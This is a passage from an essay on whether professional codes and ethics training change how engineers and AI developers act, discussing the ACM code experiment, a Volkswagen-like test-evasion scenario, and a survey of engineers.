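The British finance rules would work best on an executive who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and says nothing. An AI regulator would surely expect to hear about such an estimate and the test results behind it, so her silence would be a violation. It would not matter what she had studied, whether AI development is engineering, or whether she had joined a professional society. But she would be telling only the regulator, which might keep the information confidential or fail to act on it. The scheme also requires a regulator that can approve and remove executives,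 and AI companies don't have one.

### Evidence on whether codes change decisions

A code may fail to change conduct even when it clearly applies. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience.

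The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told 90 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them drawn from questions that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The topics included reporting problems, collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

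The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official pollution tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software to evade the tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

This result is discouraging, but the experiment was a weak test of codes in general. The comparison group had also just heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code added to that. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 74% of those who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 62% of those who didn't. That gap could easily be chance, but the study was so small that it would probably miss a real effect of that size. Reading a page about an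 imaginary employer is also very different from training for years under a code that people can lose a licence for breaking.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no significant effect, including the study of business students on which they based their own. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in their study knew that ACM had a code, so many developers have never had the chance to be influenced by it outside an experiment. NC State (2018) reported that Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still thought it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do.

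Nineteen of the students in the experiment mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students were. Real cases may therefore influence people more than principles do, which would be a good reason to teach AI developers about Challenger and the Hyatt. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics.

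The same difficulty affects a survey of more than 500 working engineers. Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that engineers trained in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. About a third had never had any such training.

The training may not have caused the difference. Engineers who already cared about the public may have chosen more ethics courses, or remembered them better when surveyed. Employers that train their staff in ethics may also make it safer to speak up. The two figures also overlap, because people can act only on problems they notice. If both describe all the engineers surveyed, the trained engineers who noticed a problem were only about 17% more likely to act than the untrained ones who did. Training might therefore do more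 to help engineers recognise a problem than to give them the courage to report it.

There seems to be no published study of whether a professional code changes what staff at AI companies do. Surveys of how worried staff are would not show this, since Jacob Coxon's account suggests that people can be very worried and keep building AI. A large AI company could learn more by giving a random half of its new technical staff training based on real cases, then comparing how many safety concerns each half raised over the following year. It would also have to check how many concerns were justified, because the training could increase the number of reports without improving safety.
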